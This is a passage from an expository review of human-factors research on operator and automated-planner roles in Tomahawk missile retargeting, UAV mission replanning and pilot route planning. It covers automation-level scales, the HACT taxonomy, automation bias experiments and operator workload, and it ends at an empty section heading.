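# Human and automated planning in Tomahawk retargeting and UAV mission replanning

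## Missile retargeting, UAV replanning and the scales of automation

Mission replanning means changing a plan already in force, usually while the mission is under way and time is short. Armed forces replan cruise missile strikes and missions by groups of unmanned vehicles. Software can discard options that would fail, recommend one of the rest, build a complete plan, or carry out a plan unless somebody stops it. Since about 2000, researchers, many of them with US Navy funding, have run experiments on how operators perform with these kinds of help. The operator supervises the missiles or vehicles and is responsible for the plan. The software, called the automated planner, may produce all or part of a route, schedule or assignment.

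Most of the experiments use one of two tasks. In retargeting, the operator redirects an in-flight missile to a different target. In unmanned-vehicle replanning, the operator and the automated planner redistribute work among several vehicles as conditions change.

### Redirecting a Tomahawk in flight

The Tomahawk is a US Navy cruise missile, launched from a ship or submarine, that can hit a target on land from about 1,000 miles away. For years, planners chose the target and route in advance, and nobody could change the missile's course after launch. In 1995, *Operator Support Concepts for Tomahawk Strike Management*, by LoPresto, Pollack and colleagues, described a planned version with a two-way communications link. The missile would report its condition and send back a single video frame of the target area, and an operator could divert it to an alternate target.

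Because of that link, someone now had to follow the strike as it unfolded, judge what the earlier missiles had destroyed, and decide whether to redirect missiles still in the air. In *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum*, Mary Cummings, an engineer then at MIT, and Stephanie Guerlain of the University of Virginia explained why this was difficult to design for. The upgrade required a whole system of human control where none had existed, so there were no experienced operators to watch or interview. Designers had to guess at good practice and test their guesses on prototypes.

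The hardest case is the emergent target, one that nobody knew about when the strike began, such as a mobile anti-aircraft launcher that stays hidden until it starts transmitting. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, report that the Navy foresaw up to 128 missiles in a single strike, some circling overhead until a target appeared. They break the operator's decision into steps. After an alert arrives, the operator or the software works out which missiles could take the new target, based on factors such as remaining fuel and warhead type. The candidates are then compared, along with the consequences of diverting each one. Finally, the operator chooses a missile and sends the commands.

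A computer can find the candidates by applying rules, and it can do this for 128 missiles far faster than a person can. Choosing the best candidate is less straightforward because "best" has no fixed meaning. Every diversion takes a missile away from another target. LoPresto and colleagues point out that this can set off a chain, in which a second missile is moved to cover the first one's target, and so on until a ship has to launch a spare. Their prototype listed the possible responses and ranked them by three rules of thumb: launch the fewest backup missiles, divert the fewest missiles, and take them from low-priority targets.

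### Reassigning unmanned vehicles

People on the ground control an unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV) at several levels. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes three nested control loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The middle one handles navigation, such as reaching waypoints on time and staying out of forbidden zones. The outermost manages the mission, which covers what the aircraft is looking for, what its sensors show, and what it should do next. A failure in an inner loop makes the loops outside it fail too, so an operator who has to fly an aircraft by hand has little attention left for the mission. One person can supervise several vehicles only if software takes over flight control and most of the navigation, which leaves the operator mainly with replanning.

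*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes a simulated mission in which a mixed team of vehicles has to find an unknown number of moving targets, track those it has found and destroy the hostile ones. Each vehicle must return to base before its fuel runs out. The operator sets goals by marking areas worth searching and choosing which tasks belong in the plan, and must approve every weapon release. The vehicles' onboard computers decide which vehicle does each task by running an auction. Each computer bids for the tasks that would add most to the score of its own vehicle's plan, neighboring vehicles exchange bids, and the highest bidder takes the task. The rounds repeat until no two vehicles claim the same task. With four vehicles and ten tasks, this takes less than a second.

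A Tomahawk can be used only once, whereas an unmanned vehicle carries out a list of tasks in sequence. A single new target can therefore reorder the schedules of the whole team, and there are soon too many possible plans to compare by hand. This is the usual argument for an automated planner, while the argument for keeping an operator is that some battlefield events involve information the planner was never given.

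### The ten-level scale

The question of how much of such a task software should do predates both weapons. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) considered it for remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed a ten-level scale from a person working unaided to a machine working alone. The scale became the field's common measure of automation and is still in use. For example, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, treat levels of automation as part of a shared language for designers. The retargeting studies used a condensed version of the scale, which the table below paraphrases with an example for each level.

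| Level | What the computer does | In missile retargeting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator searches the data on every missile in flight |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The software lists every missile that could take the new target |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shows a shortlist of three |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It names one missile |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves (management by consent) | It redirects that missile once the operator agrees |
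| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the operator vetoes it in time (management by exception) | It redirects the missile when the countdown ends |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | It redirects the missile and reports the change |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator on request | It reports the change if the operator asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator if its own rules call for it | It reports only the changes that it classes as important |
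| 10 | Decides and acts alone | It redirects missiles without reference to anyone |

Military work has focused mostly on the step from level 5, management by consent, to level 6, management by exception. Under management by consent, nothing happens until the operator approves. This is reassuring with one vehicle but burdensome with eight, because every action has to wait for the same person. Management by exception removes the wait for approval by letting the automation act unless the operator vetoes it, but an operator who is busy or confused then approves by default. The Patriot air-defense missile has a mode of each kind, and its automatic mode allows about 15 seconds for a veto.

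LoPresto and colleagues had arrived at much the same arrangements for the Tomahawk under other names. Under "manual control", the software would pass on the operator's orders and recommend nothing. Under "positive control", it would recommend actions and wait for approval. Under "passive control", it would carry out the top-ranked action unless the operator overruled it, and under "automatic control", it would keep adjusting the strike by itself. They thought a single strike could use more than one setting. Passive control might suit a missile close to the point where its old and new routes diverge, because waiting for an answer could lose the chance to divert it, and positive control might apply to everything else.

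### Authority and the source of the options

Cummings and her MIT colleague Sylvain Bruni found the scale a poor fit for planning. Its levels mostly describe authority, meaning who must approve, who may veto and who has to tell whom. They give much less detail about option generation, the work of producing candidate plans. Levels 2 to 4 distinguish a full list of options from a shortlist and a single suggestion, but in all three the computer supplies the options. No level describes an operator and an automated planner building a plan together, or an operator changing half of the planner's draft.

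Cummings and Bruni considered this a serious gap, because people can change the constraints only while options are being generated. At that stage, an operator who knows that a second launcher is likely to appear can hold a missile back. If the operator sees only the finished plan, the only choice is to accept or reject it, and a late rejection may leave no time to make another plan.

The retargeting work shows how loosely the levels of automation fit particular designs. Cummings and Guerlain considered an aid that recommends the best three missiles. In their diagram of the decision, they place it at level 4, although level 4 is a single suggestion. In their experiment, they call an aid that ranks three missiles level 2. By the wording of the scale, a shortlist of three belongs at level 3. Their argument doesn't depend on the number, but if the people who know a design best can give much the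 same aid two different levels, comparing studies by level alone will not be very useful.

Some of the trouble comes from how the scale was condensed. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, returned to the 1978 report and found a three-page table about a single decision step. It showed separately whether the person or the computer requested the options, got them, selected one, approved it, started the action and told the other party. The familiar ten-line list omits most of this. Johnson and colleagues also ask who holds the power when one party filters the options and the other has no independent way of knowing what they were. They and others have wider objections to level scales, but this one is central to planning, because a person with full formal authority over a list may have little influence over the outcome if somebody else wrote the list.

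One remedy is to keep the scale and apply it to each step separately. Cummings and Guerlain did this in the final design of their full prototype. It found the candidate missiles at level 7, acting and then informing the operator, and left the operator to choose among them at level 1. Endsley and Kaber had already treated generating options and selecting one as distinct functions in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Cummings and Bruni preferred to replace the single number with three.

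### Moderator, generator and decider

Their scheme, the human-automation collaboration taxonomy (HACT), starts from a simple account of planning. Data arrive, somebody analyzes them and develops one or more workable solutions, and somebody selects one. There is then a last opportunity to veto the selected solution, and a veto sends the process back to the start. HACT assigns three roles in this process, and a person, a computer or both together can fill each of them.

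The moderator starts the planning, prompts for the next decision and keeps track of time. The generator does the analysis and produces the possible solutions. The decider makes the final choice and holds any veto power. Each role gets a score from 2 to −2, where the minus sign only marks the computer's end of the scale.

| Score | Moderator or generator | Decider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The operator alone | The operator makes the final choice, and the software cannot veto it |
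| 1 | Mostly the operator | Either can make the choice, but only the operator can veto |
| 0 | Both in equal measure | Either can make the choice, and either can veto |
| −1 | Mostly the software | Either can make the choice, but only the software can veto |
| −2 | The software alone | The software makes the choice, and the operator cannot veto it |

In a hypothetical case, twelve Tomahawks are in the air when a mobile launcher starts transmitting, and the operator has six minutes before the last missile able to reach it flies out of range. Comparing four software designs for this case shows what the extra numbers add.

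With a filter, the software removes the seven missiles that lack the fuel or the right warhead and shows how long each of the other five will remain available. The operator compares the five and picks one. Because the software and the operator share the analysis, the generator score is 1. The operator sets the pace and makes the choice, so the scores for moderator, generator and decider are (2, 1, 2).

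With a ranked recommendation, the software also rates the five missiles by a formula and displays the best three in order. The operator can accept the first, choose another, or return to the data. The software now does most of the generating, so the score becomes (2, −1, 2). If the display showed only the three recommended missiles, the generator score would drop to −2.

To build a plan jointly, the operator first instructs the planner not to divert the missiles bound for the two most important targets and to keep one circling missile in reserve. The planner searches within those limits and proposes a diversion and a backup launch. The operator objects to the launch, changes a limit and runs the search again. The score for this case is (2, 0, 2).

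Under automatic action with a veto (−2, −2, 1), the planner reacts to the alert, selects a missile, starts a countdown and redirects the missile when the countdown ends. The operator can only stop this process.

| Design | Moderator | Generator | Decider | Nearest level on the ten-level scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ranked recommendation | 2 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Jointly built plan | 2 | 0 | 2 | None |
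| Automatic action with a veto | −2 | −2 | 1 | 6 |

The operator has the same final authority over the filtered list, the ranked list and the joint plan, but the options are produced differently, which affects what the operator knows when choosing. An operator who has compared five missiles has probably noticed that one has a weak radio link, but an operator looking at three ranked icons may not have, unless the formula took account of the link or the operator went back to check.

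An operator can hold final authority and play an even smaller part in the planning. If the software builds a complete plan for the operator to accept or reject, the decider score is still 2, but the generator score is −2. Operators in that position often accept the plan unchanged. They may do so because the plan is good or because they cannot quickly check whether it is.

Assigning the scores also requires judgment. LoPresto and colleagues' prototype offered recommendations when a missile failed but otherwise did not intervene, so its moderator score could reasonably be 0 or −1. HACT also does not score transparency, meaning how much the interface shows of the planner's reasons, uncertainty and expected results. The scores describe a design but do not predict how well people will perform with it. Experiments are needed to determine whether operators plan better at a generator score of 1,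 0 or −1, and Cummings and Bruni made a start with three strike-planning interfaces that differed only in that score.

### Brittleness, automation bias, workload and situation awareness

Four terms recur in these experiments, two for ways planning goes wrong and two for the operator's state.

Brittleness is an automated planner's failure in situations that its designers did not represent in it. The usual source is the objective function, the formula by which the planner scores plans. As Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, observe, such formulas typically take in only the variables that designers identified at the outset, with fixed weights. LoPresto and colleagues give an example for their automatic mode. The software would look for the plan that minimizes the average, over all aimpoints *i*, of

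*w(i)* × [*PDE(i)* − *PDT(i)*]²

An aimpoint is the spot a missile is aimed at. *PDE* is the probability of damage the plan is expected to achieve there, *PDT* is the probability commanders asked for, and *w* is a weight for the aimpoint's priority.

Suppose that commanders want a probability of 0.8 at two aimpoints, one with weight 3 and the other with weight 1. A missile fails, and the probability at the more important aimpoint falls to 0.5. The weighted squared errors add up to 3 × 0.3², or 0.27. Diverting a missile from the minor aimpoint restores the important one to 0.8 and lowers the minor one to 0.5, which reduces the total to 1 × 0.3², or 0.09. The diversion is therefore the better plan on the information in the formula. But the formula has no term for an intelligence report that a new launcher will soon appear beside the minor aimpoint. Because it squares the gap, it also penalizes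 damage above the requested level as heavily as damage below it, which a commander may or may not want. Researchers expose brittleness by staging a situation with a relevant fact outside the formula and checking whether the planner's best-scoring plan is still a good one. They can also run the same mission with and without an operator's guidance and compare the results.

Operators show automation bias when they follow a computer's advice without seeking or heeding evidence against it. Counting the plans they approve does not measure this bias, because approving a good plan is sensible, so researchers have to plant an error. Cummings and Guerlain did this by giving some participants intelligence that the ranking formula could not include, which made the top-ranked missile the wrong answer. They could then compare accuracy under good and bad recommendations. Trials without any recommendation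 are just as important, because people make mistakes on hard problems even without bad advice.

Workload is the demand a task puts on the operator. Researchers measure it by asking operators to rate it, recording the share of time they are busy, or adding a second task and seeing how performance on it suffers. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, cite a Tomahawk simulation that tracked the time operators spent engaged in the task. That time reached saturation when operators controlled 16 missiles instead of 8 or 12, and their performance also fell significantly.

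In *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, Cummings (2004) gave 42 Navy participants a second task, which was to answer questions from a supposed superior in a chat window. Navy ships already communicated by chat, so the questions looked like ordinary traffic. A typical question was how many missiles would have hit their targets by a given time. Cummings took slower replies as a sign that an operator had less spare capacity. Replies were slower when participants had to retarget missiles, as one would expect if reply time is a sound measure of spare capacity.

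Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan divide an operator's situation awareness into perceiving the important cues, understanding the situation they indicate, and projecting how it will develop. Operators can rate their own awareness, but they don't know what they have missed, and their ratings seem to reveal more about how they judge themselves than about their awareness. In the best-known alternative, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, researchers stop a simulation and question the operator about its current state. However, the interruptions may disturb the task, and operators who expect questions may start preparing for them.

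Cummings hoped to avoid this with the same chat questions, using the correctness of the answers to measure awareness and the delay to measure workload. The awareness scores did not differ significantly between levels of workload, and she acknowledged that the questions may not have been sensitive enough. The chat window also changed the behavior it was supposed to record. Although the instructions put chat last, many participants kept answering messages while an urgent retargeting problem waited. Those still replying ten seconds after a retargeting alert tended to score lower on the mission as a whole, with a correlation of −0.29. Cummings called this analysis exploratory because she had not planned it. Chat answers are therefore hard to interpret, since even a quick and correct one may come from an operator who has stopped attending to the missiles.

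## Replanning tests with and without a computer recommendation

Before building a full Tomahawk prototype, Cummings and Guerlain had to decide how much the software should help an operator choose a missile to divert. In a test on paper with 64 students, they compared a version that only showed which missiles could take the new target with one that also ranked them. The experiment was small, but it determined how the prototype handled the choice of missile. Three studies of flight planning from the 1990s and early 2000s help interpret the results because they were about what people do when a computer proposes a route.

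### The decision ladder

Cummings and Guerlain reached this question through the decision ladder, a diagram that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1976. It breaks a decision into activities, such as observing or comparing, and the states of knowledge those activities produce. The left side of the ladder leads up from an alert to an understanding of the situation. At the top, the decision-maker weighs the options and predicts their consequences, often several times. The right side leads down from choosing a procedure to carrying it out. The ladder shows what has to be worked out but doesn't specify whether a person or a computer does it.

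People can skip steps on the ladder. If a superior orders the operator to use a particular missile, the operator can go from the alert to the redirecting commands without comparing anything. Cummings and Guerlain proposed drawing automation on the ladder as the same kind of shortcut. The diagram then shows which states of knowledge the operator skips when software takes over each piece of work.

By this test, the operator loses very little when the software filters out unsuitable missiles, because comparing the others doesn't require knowing why one missile lacks the right warhead. A recommendation lets the operator skip the top of the ladder, where the trade-offs between missiles and targets become clear. This matters at the last step, when the operator has to confirm that the software picked the right missile. An operator who has never compared the candidates has little to check the choice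 against. Cummings and Guerlain therefore saw a risk of automation bias, but they could not use the ladder to estimate how large it was.

### One choice on the paper matrix

The students worked from a printed grid called the decision matrix. Its rows listed the missiles an operator could still redirect, and its columns listed the targets, with the new one highlighted in red. A shaded cell marked D showed where a missile was currently going. If a missile could be redirected to a target, the cell gave the time left to decide in parentheses. Empty cells marked targets the missile could not go to. Rows at the bottom showed how many missiles each target needed and how many it had.

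Cummings and Guerlain's example matrix has four missiles and a new high-priority target that needs one of them. This table rearranges the matrix around the choice of missile.

| Missile | Time left to send it to the new target | Its current target | Effect of diverting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM033 | 10 minutes | T112, low priority | T112 loses its only missile |
| RM036 | 9 minutes | T118, medium priority | T118 loses its only missile |
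| RM034 | 6 minutes | T115, high priority | T115 keeps two of the three it needs |
| LM037 | Cannot take the new target | T117, low priority | Not applicable |

A student with the plain matrix would find three candidates in the red column. LM033 is the natural choice, since it leaves the most time and gives up only a low-priority target. RM034 is harder to judge because its target would still have two missiles, but that target is important and the chance to divert the missile disappears first. The matrix also gave times for sending missiles to some of the other targets, so a student could look for a replacement for the diverted missile.

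In the other version, a small circle appeared beside each candidate's time. A black circle meant the best fit, and a white one meant a poor fit. The formula for the circles used time to impact, the priorities of the missile and the target, whether the missile could loiter, and its remaining loiter time.

Cummings and Guerlain do not give the wording of the intelligence that contradicted the circles in some trials, but one of their examples of a fact the formula leaves out is failing communications. Suppose LM033 has the black circle and a report arrives that its radio link is degrading. The circle stays black, and a student who takes the report seriously has to reject the top recommendation and compare RM036 with RM034.

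### Faster decisions, with more errors after bad advice

The researchers recruited 70 undergraduates from a University of Virginia class on human-machine interfaces. The students had about an hour and a half of training, including six practice sessions, and then took a quiz on reading the matrix. Six did poorly and dropped out. The remaining 64 each completed two trials about five minutes apart, one with the circles and one without. In each trial, the students heard a scenario read aloud, saw a map of missiles and targets projected at the front of the room, and circled an answer on the paper matrix. Fellow students timed them with stopwatches.

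For half the students, the trial with circles included intelligence that made the top-ranked missile the wrong answer. Cummings and Guerlain varied the order of the trials across students so that practice would not favor either version.

The students decided faster with the circles, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (F(1,62) = 37.1, p < .001). The partial eta squared was .374, so the circles accounted for about 37% of the variation in decision time after setting aside the other effects in the analysis. Cummings and Guerlain do not report average times, so the saving in seconds is unknown. Whether the recommendation was right or wrong made no difference to speed.

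Accuracy did not differ significantly between the trials with and without circles (p = .222). But among answers given with the circles, errors were more common when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = .024). Cummings and Guerlain concluded that the aid seemed to create a bias and that designers should change it or leave it out. They acknowledged that the accuracy tests did not establish cause and effect.

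The lack of an overall difference in accuracy depends on how often the researchers made the advice wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 28 of 32 students answer correctly after good advice and 20 of 32 after bad advice. Their combined accuracy is 75%. If students without circles also score 75%, the aid appears to have no effect, even though good advice helped and bad advice hurt. If the advice were right nine times in ten and the two success rates stayed the same, accuracy with the circles would be 85%. An experiment in which half the recommendations are wrong is a good way to look for bias, but its average accuracy does not predict performance well for an aid that is usually right.

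A more serious problem is that Cummings and Guerlain mention the contradictory intelligence only for trials with the circles, and do not say whether any student had to deal with it without them. If nobody did, the students with bad advice also had a harder task, because they had to notice an extra fact and work out what it changed. Some of them might have made the same mistake on a matrix without circles. To separate bias from difficulty, the researchers needed a group with the intelligence but no circles. The effect of the bad advice would be the difference in accuracy between that group and the students who had both.

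Students with contradictory intelligence took no longer to decide than the others. This hints that many of them did not stop to weigh it, but they may also have found it easy to absorb, so the decision times are not conclusive.

There is also a problem with the statistics. Cummings and Guerlain used the McNemar test for both accuracy comparisons. This test needs paired yes-or-no results, such as two answers from the same person. It sets aside everyone who was right both times or wrong both times and looks at the rest. If *b* people were right only with the circles and *c* people were right only without them, the test statistic is

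(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

If the aid makes no difference, *b* and *c* should be about equal and the statistic should be small. The test suits this comparison because every student answered once with circles and once without.

A paired test does not suit the comparison of right and wrong recommendations, because each student saw only one set of circles and the two sets of answers came from different people. A chi-square test for independent groups or Fisher's exact test would be the usual choice. Cummings and Guerlain do not explain what they paired. They may have matched each student's recommendation, right or wrong, with the same student's answer, right or wrong. In that case the test compared the number of correct recommendations with the number of correct answers, which does not show whether bad advice causes errors.

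The result could still be real. The invented counts above would give a p-value of about .02 on an ordinary chi-square test. But Cummings and Guerlain show the actual counts only as bars in a chart, and without them the reported .024 is weak evidence. The experiment shows most clearly that a ranking speeds up the choice. Its evidence that a ranking misleads people is only suggestive, though consistent with other research. Cummings and Guerlain cite Sarter and Schroeder's 2001 study of pilots handling ice in flight, which did compare pilots with and without advice. Pilots with accurate advice did better than pilots with none, and pilots with inaccurate advice did worse.

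In a 2004 conference paper on the Tomahawk experiment, Cummings gives the two versions different level numbers and describes the groups differently than in the fuller account with Guerlain, so readers may find the experiment hard to recognize. The fuller account is the better guide to what the students did.

### A filter without a ranking

Because of these results, the software in the full prototype finds the feasible missiles but does not rank them, and the operator chooses among them. Cummings and Guerlain described this as a cautious starting point for a weapon that nobody had yet operated, and planned to reconsider recommendations after learning from simulations how people made these decisions.

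The design gives up speed, the only benefit the experiment established. That may be acceptable when the operator has six to ten minutes, as in the printed example, and only one decision to make. It is harder to accept when several alerts arrive together. The experiment also did not test the filter, since both versions of the matrix used it. If the software had wrongly left a cell empty because of a bad fuel reading, an operator using either version would have seen no candidate there.

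In *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, Jones and Guerlain (2004) tested the matrix by having 42 University of Virginia students manage simulated strikes of 8, 12 or 16 missiles, either with the matrix or without it. They concluded that it was a useful aid. This supports showing operators the feasible missiles in one place, but doesn't show whether adding a ranking would help or hurt.

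The researchers had also hoped to confirm earlier estimates of how many missiles one person can handle, but could not. Those estimates came from simulations with 42 Navy personnel.

### How many missiles one operator can manage

The Navy participants used two screens. One showed a map of the missiles and targets, with a time bar for launches, impacts and remaining fuel. The other showed the decision matrix and a chat window. Performance with 16 missiles dropped on three measures. The researchers compared this to air traffic control, where controllers managing 17 aircraft do worse than those managing 10 or 11. They also suggested that, as a general rule, performance drops once operators are busy more than 70% of the time.

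The failure to repeat the missile estimates with students is a reason not to treat 16 missiles as a fixed limit. Students and Navy personnel may differ in experience and motivation. The number of missiles is also only a rough guide to workload, since 16 missiles on undisturbed routes may require less work than eight with three alerts in quick succession.

The 70% rule avoids part of this problem because it measures how busy the operator is. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, accept it as a threshold that several studies support, but they consider busy time a crude measure because it lumps together different kinds of work. They start instead from a formula for the number of vehicles that one person can control:

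capacity = *NT* / *IT* + 1

Here *NT*, the neglect time, is how long a vehicle can operate without help before its performance falls too low, and *IT*, the interaction time, is how long the operator needs to correct it. If each vehicle can go eight minutes without help and then needs two minutes of attention, the operator's capacity is 8/2 + 1, or five vehicles. The formula assumes that the operator responds at once. In practice, a vehicle may wait because the operator is helping another one or has not noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the interaction time. If the wait averages two minutes, the capacity in the example drops to 8/4 + 1, or three.

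In a simulation with four unmanned aircraft, including waiting time lowered the predicted operator capacity by as much as 67%, and the largest part of the waiting came from operators losing track of the situation. A recommended ranking of missiles shortens both the time an operator spends on a decision and the queue behind it, but does not help an operator who has not noticed the alert.

The chat window caused some of this inattention. In Cummings's chat study, replies slowed as the number of missiles and the complexity of the scenario rose. The correlation noted earlier between answering messages during a retargeting alert and a lower overall score (p = .008) accounts for about 9% of the variation in scores. It remained when Cummings controlled for the other main variables in a regression (coefficient −0.218, p = .015).

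Part of this relationship follows from how she calculated the score, which combined decision accuracy with decision time. Participants who finish a chat message before turning to a missile will usually take longer to decide. To show that chat also harmed their judgment, she would have needed to report accuracy separately.

The two accounts of the Navy simulations also differ on situation awareness. The capacity results showed a significant drop in awareness with 16 missiles, but the chat paper's measure did not, possibly because of how the researchers grouped the conditions. The evidence on performance is firmer than the evidence on awareness.

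### Airline pilots and computer-proposed routes

The Tomahawk studies recorded which missile people chose but gave little insight into how they chose it. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied this kind of reasoning directly by asking 30 airline pilots to think aloud as they rerouted a flight around bad weather. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying.

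Ten pilots used each of three designs. In the first, called sketching-only, pilots drew a route on a map by clicking from one navigation point to the next, and the computer calculated fuel, arrival times and recommended altitudes. The second design kept the sketching tool and added a search function. Pilots could set limits on turbulence and rain, and the computer would find the shortest route within them. The third design included both tools and displayed a computer-proposed route as soon as the case opened.

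All the pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order. In the first, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland to the Chicago area. In the second, a flight from Oakland to Joliet could pass north or south of a storm, but winds made the northern route faster and more economical. The number of pilots, out of ten, who took each course was as follows.

| Design | Case 1: chose the computer's route or drew the same one | Case 1: explored more than one route in detail | Case 2: went north | Case 2: explored both directions in detail |
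|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 2 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Search on request | 9 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Automatic proposal | 9 | 1 | 10 | 4 |

In the first case, every pilot went north of the storms. Six of the ten who had to draw their own route chose a path farther from the weather than the computer's. The researchers traced this to one point on the route, where the pilot had to choose between continuing east and turning toward the destination. Pilots drawing their own route had to zoom in there to pick the next leg. They saw how close the more direct path came to the forecast storm, which made them consider that the forecast might be wrong. Most pilots given a computer-generated route looked at it on the national map, saw that it cleared the storms, and accepted it.

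Layton and colleagues were reluctant to call this overreliance, and their records of what pilots looked at support them. Nine or ten pilots in every group checked the radar weather. The one clear difference was that all ten sketching pilots displayed the network of air routes, compared with five of those who received an automatic proposal. The pilots with a proposal never had to make the small choice that would have drawn their attention to the weather's uncertainty. The researchers had predicted this effect in general terms, but not in this case.

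None of the routes in the first case was bad, so that case does not show that the computer's proposal made anyone's decision worse. The second case required searching a large number of possible routes, which computers do well, and pilots with the computer's help made better choices. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, compared with one of the 20 pilots who had access to computer-generated routes. Going south used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the sketching pilots had not looked at the wind map and did not realize that they would face a headwind.

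Results from the second design suggest that the early timing of the automatic proposal does not explain the pilots' narrower search, at least in the first case. Pilots using the second design saw a computer-generated route only when they asked for one, usually after looking at the weather. Nine of ten still accepted it, and only one explored another route in detail, the same numbers as for the automatic design. The larger difference was between pilots who built a route leg by leg and pilots who received a finished one.

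Layton and colleagues designed a third case so that the computer's first proposal would be poor. On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer treated the weather forecast as certain and proposed an eastern route through a gap between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas can grow quickly, and the gap could have closed. When a pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and rain, the computer found a western route. The automatic design used the strict limits by default, so its users saw the eastern route first.

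In *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, the team describes repeating the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan flights with the crew. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) draws on both groups and concludes that an early recommendation can affect how a person assesses the situation as well as which alternatives look attractive. If this is right, giving a person the final say is an incomplete safeguard, because the recommendation may already have influenced the judgment meant to check it.

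### Replanning a route in seconds

In *Interaction of automation and time pressure in a route replanning task*, Johnson, Kuchar and colleagues (2002) studied a military version of the problem in which people, unlike the airline pilots, had very little time to explore. Participants saw a route on a screen, the surroundings suddenly changed, and they had to move the route's waypoints before time ran out. A good route avoided hazards, reached the target on time and stayed within the fuel limit.

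Participants replanned routes either without help from the computer or starting from a change it generated. One kind of automation reduced exposure to hazards, another ensured that the route met its time and fuel limits, and a third did both. The researchers ran two experiments, each with four time limits for replanning, which ranged from 20 to 55 seconds in the first and from 20 to 125 seconds in the second.

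Automation helped less as people had more time to work. This is relevant to the Tomahawk decision to do without a ranking, because an operator with several minutes for one choice can probably make the comparison unaided. If the operator has only 20 seconds, a reasonable proposal may be much better than anything they could produce alone.

The middle levels of automation led to more routing errors than either full automation or none, probably because a partial solution is easy to spoil. If the computer's route avoids every hazard but uses too much fuel, the person has to shorten it without moving the aircraft back into danger. That person may not know why the computer put each waypoint where it did, whereas someone who drew the whole route would. More automation is therefore not always better, even when each added function is useful.

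Participants with the most automated suggestions were reluctant to change them, even when significant improvements were still possible. Johnson and colleagues' task lasted seconds, but they found the same tendency to settle for the computer's route as Layton and colleagues. Under the shortest time limits, leaving a decent route alone may be sensible, because time could run out before the person improves it. The reluctance is a bigger problem when the person has time to look for a better route.

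### Checking an emergency plan

In *Development and evaluation of a cockpit decision-aid for emergency trajectory generation*, Chen and Pritchett (2001) tested a computer aid that checked the pilot's plan but did not propose one. Airline pilots had to plan a quick and safe descent to a runway during an emergency. They entered a series of planned actions, and the aid ran a fast simulation of the flight to predict where those actions would lead.

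*Techniques For Improving Pilot Recovery From System Failures* (Pritchett, 2001) reports that in the simulator, having the computer check a plan the pilot had entered significantly harmed pilots' performance and increased their workload. The other two studies make this approach appealing, because the pilot has to think through the problem without an early recommendation to narrow the search, and the computer still catches mistakes. But pilots have little attention to spare in an emergency, and entering a detailed plan probably took more of it than the check was worth.

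The pilots did need some help, since in 6 of the 72 simulator runs they failed to settle the aircraft on the radio beams that guide it to the runway. Pritchett concluded that a practical aid must suggest safe trajectories itself. That conclusion goes beyond the experiment, which showed that one aid that checked plans did harm, not whether one that suggested plans would help. A follow-up study, *Empirical evaluations of pilot planning behavior in emergency situations* (2001), examined whether the interface or the task itself had caused the difficulty, and how well pilots could quickly judge a computer-generated plan.

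The other half of Pritchett's project suggests why the second question matters. Twelve Army helicopter pilots used an experimental warning display through a series of simulated failures. In the last one, the left engine was losing power, but the display showed a fault in the right engine and an instruction to shut it down. Some instruments contradicted the display. A pilot who followed it without checking the instruments shut down the only good engine and crashed. Pritchett reports that the pilots relied too heavily on the display when its information was false or misleading. They were diagnosing a fault rather than planning a route, but they also had to check a firm instruction under pressure.

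Even a reliable trajectory planner would have to account for the type of emergency. In some of Chen and Pritchett's emergencies, pilots were willing to exceed the aircraft's normal flight limits to land sooner, while in others they preferred to stay well within the limits and take longer. A fire on board and a damaged wing call for different plans, even from the same position and altitude. A formula with a fixed weighting of time against risk would suit some emergencies and produce poor proposals in others. Fifteen years later, Pritchett and Ockerman (2016), in *Supporting mixed-initiative emergency flight planning by portraying procedure context information*, were still working on how a pilot and a computer could share this kind of planning.

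## Matching Tomahawk missiles to missions with three interfaces

One of Layton and colleagues' designs let airline pilots set limits on a computer's search before it produced a route. Cummings and Bruni studied a similar arrangement for a stage of Tomahawk strikes before retargeting, when the missiles are still aboard ships and submarines and somebody has to decide which missile will fly which mission. The Navy has its own software for this step. Cummings and Bruni built three experimental interfaces that divided the planning differently between operator and computer, and tested them with 20 US Navy personnel. Their laboratory at MIT later ran a second experiment on what people do when their orders change with 90 seconds left.

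### Hard and soft constraints

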